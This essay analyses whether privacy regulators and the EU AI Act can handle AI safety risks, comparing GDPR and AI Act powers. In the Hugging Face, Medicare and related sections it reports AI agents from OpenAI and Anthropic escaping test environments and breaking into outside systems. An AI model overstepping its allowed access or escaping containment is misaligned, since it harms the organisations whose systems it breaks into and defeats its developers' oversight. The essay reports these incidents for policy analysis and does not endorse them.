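The accuracy principle gives people a way to complain when a chatbot invents something about them. In April 2024 the Austrian group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date and could only block information about him. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint against OpenAI, this time with Norway's authority, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public profile. ChatGPT had produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with true details such as the name of his home town.

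Holmen's case, the Norwegian one, is the more serious of the two because a reader who recognised the true details might also believe the false ones. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model to stop it from producing that output again. Such an order would go further than the explanations and objection forms that regulators have usually obtained. It is unclear how either complaint ended.

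In the Canadian findings on Grok, the commissioner held that a fake image is a person's information if it appears to show that person, even though what it shows is false. On the same reasoning, an invented doping ban would be information about the rower, though a developer might object that it is not because no record of the event exists.

The accuracy principle does not cover false statements about the world. Suppose the rower asks a chatbot how many painkillers she can safely take after an injury, and it recommends a dangerous dose. Her question contains personal data, so the company has to keep it secure. But Article 5(1)(d) does not require the company to be right about drugs, even though a wrong dose could hurt her much more than a wrong date of birth.

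### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This loss of control makes the incident a good test of how well data protection law handles severe risks.

It is unclear whether the agents reached any personal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that they had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face was still checking whether the incident had affected customers' or partners' data. A commentator's later account, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), mentions one database and five customer datasets that seemed to be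 related to benchmarks, which are tests of AI models. Test questions and the passwords that computer programs use to contact each other need not contain anything about a living person. The database may have contained personal data, but its contents are not public.

If the agents did reach personal data, the duties to secure the data and report the breach would have applied first to Hugging Face, the victim. Article 33 requires the controller of the exposed data to report the breach, however the intruder got in. Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement agencies but did not mention data protection authorities. After an earlier breach in 2024, it had told both, according to *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024). This time, it may have concluded that it had no personal data breach to report, or reported one without saying so.

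OpenAI's own duties are harder to establish. Article 32 required OpenAI to protect the personal data it handled, but the article does not require a company to protect other people's systems from its agents. If the test was not meant to involve personal data, Article 35 did not require OpenAI to carry out an impact assessment either.

An authority could argue more directly that, if the agents copied personal data, OpenAI processed that data without a legal basis, since the Spanish regulator holds controllers responsible for what their agents do. OpenAI would reply that it was not the controller, because it had never decided that the agents should copy the data. The authority might answer that OpenAI chose to run the agents and gave them their tools. No authority is known to have made this argument, and winning it would do little for safety. The case would be about the copied files, so the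 authority would have no clear reason to examine how the agents escaped or whether OpenAI should have been running the test at all.

Other public bodies did respond. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after agents from both companies hacked other firms. By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission is acting under the AI Act. In the United States, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking for an explanation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

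One of OpenAI's agents also breached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI executive apologised to members of the Australian parliament for the breach. A privacy regulator has a much more obvious interest in a system that handles patients' data than in a store of test questions, so much depends on what an agent happens to find, even though the developer has failed to prevent a break-in in both cases.

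### A harmless chatbot and a dangerous model

Two hypothetical products, both made by companies with offices in Dublin, illustrate the gap. The first is a chatbot that helps people sleep. It can do little except suggest breathing exercises, but it stores what users tell it about their insomnia, medication and depression. The second is a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals and power stations. Its developer removed personal data from the code and technical manuals used to train it, and only the company's researchers use it.

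| Question | Sleep chatbot | Hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company assess the risks under Article 35? | Yes, if it handles health data on a large scale | Probably not for the model's hacking abilities |
| Must it secure the system under Article 32? | Yes, because the chats are personal data | Not the model itself, if it contains no personal data |
| Must it report a theft to the authority? | Yes, if somebody steals the chats and this could harm users | No, if somebody steals only the model |
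| What can the authority readily examine? | The chats, the safeguards and the product's design | Whether the developer really removed the personal data |
| What is the worst likely outcome? | Thousands of people's medical secrets become public | Attackers shut down a hospital |

The sleep chatbot's developer has more duties under data protection law, although its product is much less dangerous. These duties arise from handling personal data, and a model's ability to attack a hospital does not depend on whether its training data included people's names.

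Data protection law might still partly cover the hacking model. Its developer processed personal data when it collected the manuals and removed their authors' names, and that work needed a legal basis. The developer would also have to prove that the model is anonymous. The researchers' prompts are personal data too if the company can link them to named employees. An authority could open an investigation on any of these grounds, but the developer could answer every question about them without revealing what the model can do.

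A more ambitious authority could rely on Article 35 of the GDPR, which refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms" and so covers more than privacy. Recital 75 mentions physical damage as a possible result of processing. The authority could argue that collecting the manuals was the first step towards a model that endangers patients, and that the developer should have assessed that danger as well.

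However, the risk has to result from the processing of personal data, and the developer could point out that the model would be just as dangerous if the manuals had never contained a name. The argument would be stronger if the personal data contributed to the danger, for example if the developer had trained the model on real employees' emails so that it could imitate them and trick their colleagues into revealing passwords. Otherwise, the GDPR would probably become relevant to the model's hacking abilities only after somebody had used it to break into a system holding personal data, such as a hospital's records. The hospital, rather than the developer, would then have 72 hours to report the breach.

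## Should data protection authorities be used for safety oversight?

Data protection authorities are well suited to dealing with AI harms to individuals but poorly suited to preventing severe risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The EU can address those risks through the European Commission, which has had the power to test the most capable AI models and fine their developers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Commission is preparing its first formal investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what the two companies did. Many other countries have a privacy regulator but no safety regulator, so they must either use the privacy regulator for safety oversight or go without that oversight.

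### The case for using them

On 16 July 2024, about two weeks before the AI Act entered into force, the EDPB recommended that governments make data protection authorities supervisors under the Act in certain cases, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*. Its reason, quoted in Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*, was the authorities' "experience and expertise in dealing with the impact of AI on fundamental rights". Parts of the EDPB's argument apply to safety more widely, though it did not ask to supervise the most capable models.

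Data protection authorities already have powers over many foreign companies, so nobody has to wait for a legislature to create them. They can also act quickly, as they did on ChatGPT in Italy and on Grok. Well over a hundred countries have data protection laws, far more than have a law on AI safety.

The independence of data protection authorities may matter even more, because they are not supposed to weigh threats of trade retaliation. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on models, is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and so has to weigh such threats. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the EU's law on dominant digital platforms, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported.

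The authorities can also step in before a launch, as a safety regulator would want to. Ireland's Data Protection Commission calls its voluntary reviews a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", a setting in which a company can develop a product with a regulator's guidance. In these reviews, however, the commission looks for risks to personal data.

### Objections and replies

A public body may use its powers only for the purposes set by law. If an authority used the GDPR to find out whether a model could help build a weapon, the developer could ask a court to strike down the request. The economist Jeremy Bertomeu made a political version of this objection when he complained that the Garante had not consulted elected officials. EU legislators have also given the Commission exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which suggests that they did not want national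 privacy regulators to enforce them.

Canada's privacy commissioner has in effect replied to the objection to using data protection authorities for safety oversight, since he based his safety recommendations about Grok on ordinary privacy rules. The objection is strong against inquiries into weapons or loss of control, but weak against inquiries into fake nude images, where the harm comes from the use of someone's data.

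Testing whether a model can break into a power station also takes specialists whom privacy regulators have had little reason to hire. The EDPB can cite its members' experience, but only with AI's effects on people's rights. The AI Office is short of staff too. The unit with the new powers had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web, compared with the Irish regulator's 295 for all its work. But the AI Office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and appoint outsiders to evaluate a model. Governments could give privacy regulators similar help, but would then pay for the same expertise twice.

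National authorities may give a developer contradictory orders. The Cross-Border Data Forum raised this concern about Berlin's notice against DeepSeek. The EDPB can settle disputes between authorities by a binding vote, but that works best for companies with a lead authority, which DeepSeek does not have. Contradictory orders would do more damage in safety cases. A developer can show different privacy notices in Italy and Germany, but it usually trains one model for everybody and cannot train it in two incompatible ways.

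Developers may respond to strict orders by withdrawing or delaying their products, as Italy's deputy prime minister complained in the case of ChatGPT. The Irish regulator replies that time before launch lets a company fix a product before it affects anyone. A safety regulator may also want a dangerous product delayed. However, a local delay doesn't prevent harm from the product's use elsewhere. A model sold only in Brazil could still help criminals attack a hospital in Poland.

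If data protection authorities also took on safety oversight, their privacy enforcement could suffer, and the campaign group noyb already considers that enforcement too weak in Ireland. The EDPB replies that governments should provide extra staff and money for the new work.

Safety oversight and privacy protection would conflict even if data protection authorities had more money. To catch dangerous uses of a chatbot, a developer has to examine what people type and keep records of it, while a privacy regulator generally wants it to examine less and delete sooner. An authority responsible for both would settle this conflict internally, whereas two separate bodies would probably have to debate it with each other. A legislature can make the choice easier by requiring specific kinds of monitoring, because the GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal duty.

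### How the AI Act compares

The law firm Cooley points out that the AI Act, like the GDPR, applies to companies outside the EU. The AI Act's test is simpler, because it covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is. A regulator does not have to show that the developer monitored anybody or that the model contains personal data. The table follows the text as amended in July 2026, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law is separate from the similarly named bill to change the GDPR.

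| Matter | GDPR | AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What brings in a foreign developer | Offering goods or services to people in the EU, or monitoring their behaviour there | Placing a model on the EU market, even free of charge |
| Local representative | Receives letters, keeps records and provides information | Also checks the developer's compliance, keeps the technical documents for ten years, and must resign and tell the AI Office if it believes the developer is breaking the Act |
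| Severe risks | No specific duties | Test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| What the regulator can examine | Personal data, premises and equipment | The model itself, including its source code |
| Keeping a product off the market | An order that restricts or bans the processing | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with a fine for ignoring it |
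| Highest fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Enforcer | National authorities | The Commission alone |

The duties on severe risks apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights among its examples. The AI Office therefore handles, as part of its regular work, the questions that a data protection authority would find hardest.

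The company in Seoul that publishes its model for anyone to download would find it harder to stay outside the AI Act than outside the GDPR, because the Act covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. The company could still argue that a download page open to the whole world is not supply on the EU market. If the model is open-source, the company does not need a representative and can skip most of the documents, unless the model poses systemic risk.

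The Commission can also use its powers to get information it once had to ask for as a favour. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. Article 101 of the AI Act now allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". She is right that the Act applies, but American courts still refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

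### Can the Commission take a model off the market?

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict a model on the European market and that its strongest power is to impose a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* does allow the Commission to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the developer risks a fine if it fails to do so. But if the developer still refuses, Scannell is right, because the Act's provisions on models give the Commission no further step, such as blocking the model itself.

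A GDPR limitation order forbids the processing outright, and an authority can issue one overnight, but in practice it still relies on fines when a company disobeys. Scannell adds that a restriction might not matter if people could still get the model online, a problem European regulators already have with DeepSeek's published models.

The Commission has firmer powers over AI systems, the finished products that people use. Since the July amendments, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems made by the developer of their underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and of systems built into very large online platforms. It can prohibit such a system or have it withdrawn from a national market. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until the company obeys. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is at most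 about €1.4 million a day.

These powers enforce the rules on systems, such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The duties on systemic risk are in the chapter on models. The AI Office therefore seems to have a more direct way to remove a chatbot that is not disclosed as a machine than a model whose developer ignored the danger of a cyberattack.

Cases may also take years. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission consulted in October on procedural rules for its cases about AI systems. Under the draft, it would normally have five years to impose a fine, but each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A regulator needs time to prepare a sound case, but a developer could replace its products many times in ten years.

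### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases arose from tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Around the end of August, news emerged that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

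Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin. The Commission has sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies. They cover how companies secure their models (including whether the models run in environments they cannot escape), how outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor their use. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation. As of 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation, and Stanciuc reported that the decision could slip to January.

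Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the main legal difficulty, which is whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an escape is not a planned test. Bloomberg's sources and the people quoted by MLex suggest several ways to resolve this difficulty.

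| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| European Commission | A company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market; the Commission will decide case by case |
| Bloomberg's unnamed sources | The incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research |
| Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act | The Commission should clarify its reading soon; if the exemption is broad, the EU should update the Act |
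| Risto Uuk, Future of Life Institute | The Act cannot contain a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its controlled environment |
| Barry Scannell, William Fry | The Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models |

The Commission's suggestion fits the text poorly, because the Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that tests its own model has not supplied it to anyone. The argument about risk assessment is better. Under Article 55, developers must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the exemption covered everything that happens before launch.

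OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that the duty begins only when they release the model. Even if that is right, they would have to account for the risks of its development once it was on sale. Uuk's point is attractive as policy, but a court would need support for it in the text of the Act. Lagodinsky's demand for clarity makes sense on either reading, because developers need to know what the law requires before they run their next test.

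The exemption may also be too narrow for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, may have to meet the same requirements as Meta or Google. A university group could have duties under the Act for sharing a small model, while a large company has none for privately testing a far more dangerous one.

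An advantage of data protection law is that it can apply before a product is launched. Article 2(8) of the AI Act says that research and testing must still comply with other EU law, and the GDPR has no general exemption for unreleased products. If a developer tests an agent in Dublin on real people's emails, the Irish regulator can investigate immediately.

### The roles the AI Act gives data protection authorities

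The AI Act leaves data protection authorities' GDPR powers intact and adds some others, mostly concerning "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists by use. For systems used in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections, each government must appoint as supervisor either the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including independence.

This role gives the supervisor access to more than personal data. Suppose Polish police buy software that compares faces in public photographs with pictures of suspects. The supervisor could examine all the data used to train and test the software. It could also see the source code if this was necessary and it had exhausted other ways of checking the system. If missing information about an underlying general-purpose model kept it from finishing its investigation, it could ask the AI Office, which would have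 30 days to supply any relevant information.

Data protection authorities have further roles even where they are not the supervisor:

- They can ask the supervisor for documents about high-risk systems that they need for their own work. If the documents do not settle whether somebody's fundamental rights have been infringed, they can ask the supervisor to organise a test. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that this provision is for bodies that already have powers over fundamental rights under national law.
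- They take part in official test programmes, called regulatory sandboxes, when a system there processes personal data.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also supervises the AI systems those institutions use.

Data protection authorities asked for greater involvement in the new EU-level sandbox and a clear role alongside the AI Office, according to Mondaq's January 2026 account of their opinion on the amendments. The final law requires the AI Office to work closely with the relevant authorities in that sandbox, but leaves the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission. The amendments also postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026, so much of the authorities' new role has yet to begin.

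This division of labour is sensible. It makes privacy regulators responsible for the systems that most directly affect identifiable people, and leaves oversight of dangerous capabilities to a body that can test for them. It is weakest when an incident concerns both regulators. If an escaped agent copies patients' records, the privacy regulator can ask about the records and the AI Office can ask about the escape, but each may need the other's findings.

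### Does European regulation spread?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world through its market. Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) lists five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and strict standards. The rules must concern something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as European consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

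In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the AI Act was final, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they sell abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other countries copy the EU's law. They tentatively expected both for parts of the Act, and thought the *de facto* effect particularly likely among large American companies with high-risk systems.

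The evidence for a *de jure* effect is good in privacy law. Brazil's data protection act, for example, closely resembles the GDPR. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. European law already contained both ideas, although a country could arrive at them independently.

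There is less evidence that companies change their products worldwide. Some of OpenAI's changes after the Italian order reached people outside Europe, but X's promise about Grok and Meta's pause after talks with the Irish regulator applied only to Europeans' data. X and Meta could easily treat people differently by region, so Bradford's last condition did not hold.

Duties on the model itself should spread to other countries more easily. If the EU makes a developer test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons and fix any problems it finds, users in Brazil benefit too, because the developer is unlikely to train a second, more dangerous model for them. The developer can still avoid these duties by launching in Europe late or not at all. It could also limit its changes to a filter on the European version, which wouldn't protect users elsewhere.

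The effect also depends on the EU keeping its own rules. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticizes legislators for reopening key parts of the AI Act before they had started to apply. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, campaigns against deregulation, and the amendments also strengthened the AI Office. Still, companies have less reason to redesign products around a deadline that may move, and other governments have less reason to copy a law that the EU is rewriting.

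### What a safety law could borrow from privacy law

A safety law could, like the GDPR, apply wherever a product has effects, regardless of where the company is. The AI Act already does this for some systems by covering foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. Legislators should avoid terms like "monitoring", over which Clearview and the British regulator have been litigating for years. A test based on measurable quantities, such as a company's number of local users or the computing power used in training, would be harder to dispute.

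The requirement to appoint a local representative is also easy to copy into other laws. Friedl (2025) calls it an established pattern in EU product and technology law, found in the rules on online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices as well as the GDPR. The AI Act's version is an improvement because the representative must resign and inform the regulator if it has reason to think the developer is breaching its obligations. However, a local representative would not by itself let a safety regulator collect a fine from a foreign developer.

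A law could address this by requiring foreign developers to deposit money or provide a bank guarantee before they launch, much as the court in Rome required a guarantee from OpenAI during its appeal. A deposit would burden small developers more than large ones, so a legislature might require it only for the most capable models. The requirement would not affect a company that never enters the market.

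Privacy regulators have had the most success when they set conditions for market access, as with OpenAI in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea. A safety regulator could similarly require developers to get an outside evaluation before selling a model. The main limit would still be that a country with a small market can demand little on its own. Several countries could demand more by agreeing on the same conditions, because a developer that refused would lose all their markets.

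A safety law could also apply earlier than the AI Act does. The GDPR covers a company within its territorial scope from the moment it starts collecting personal data, while the AI Act's duties depend largely on a model reaching the market. A country could impose safety duties on a developer when it begins a large training run or first gives an agent access to the internet. The country could enforce these duties directly against developers on its own territory. It could not inspect a training run in California without American consent, but it could refuse to let the developer launch the model in its market later without records of how the model was trained and tested.
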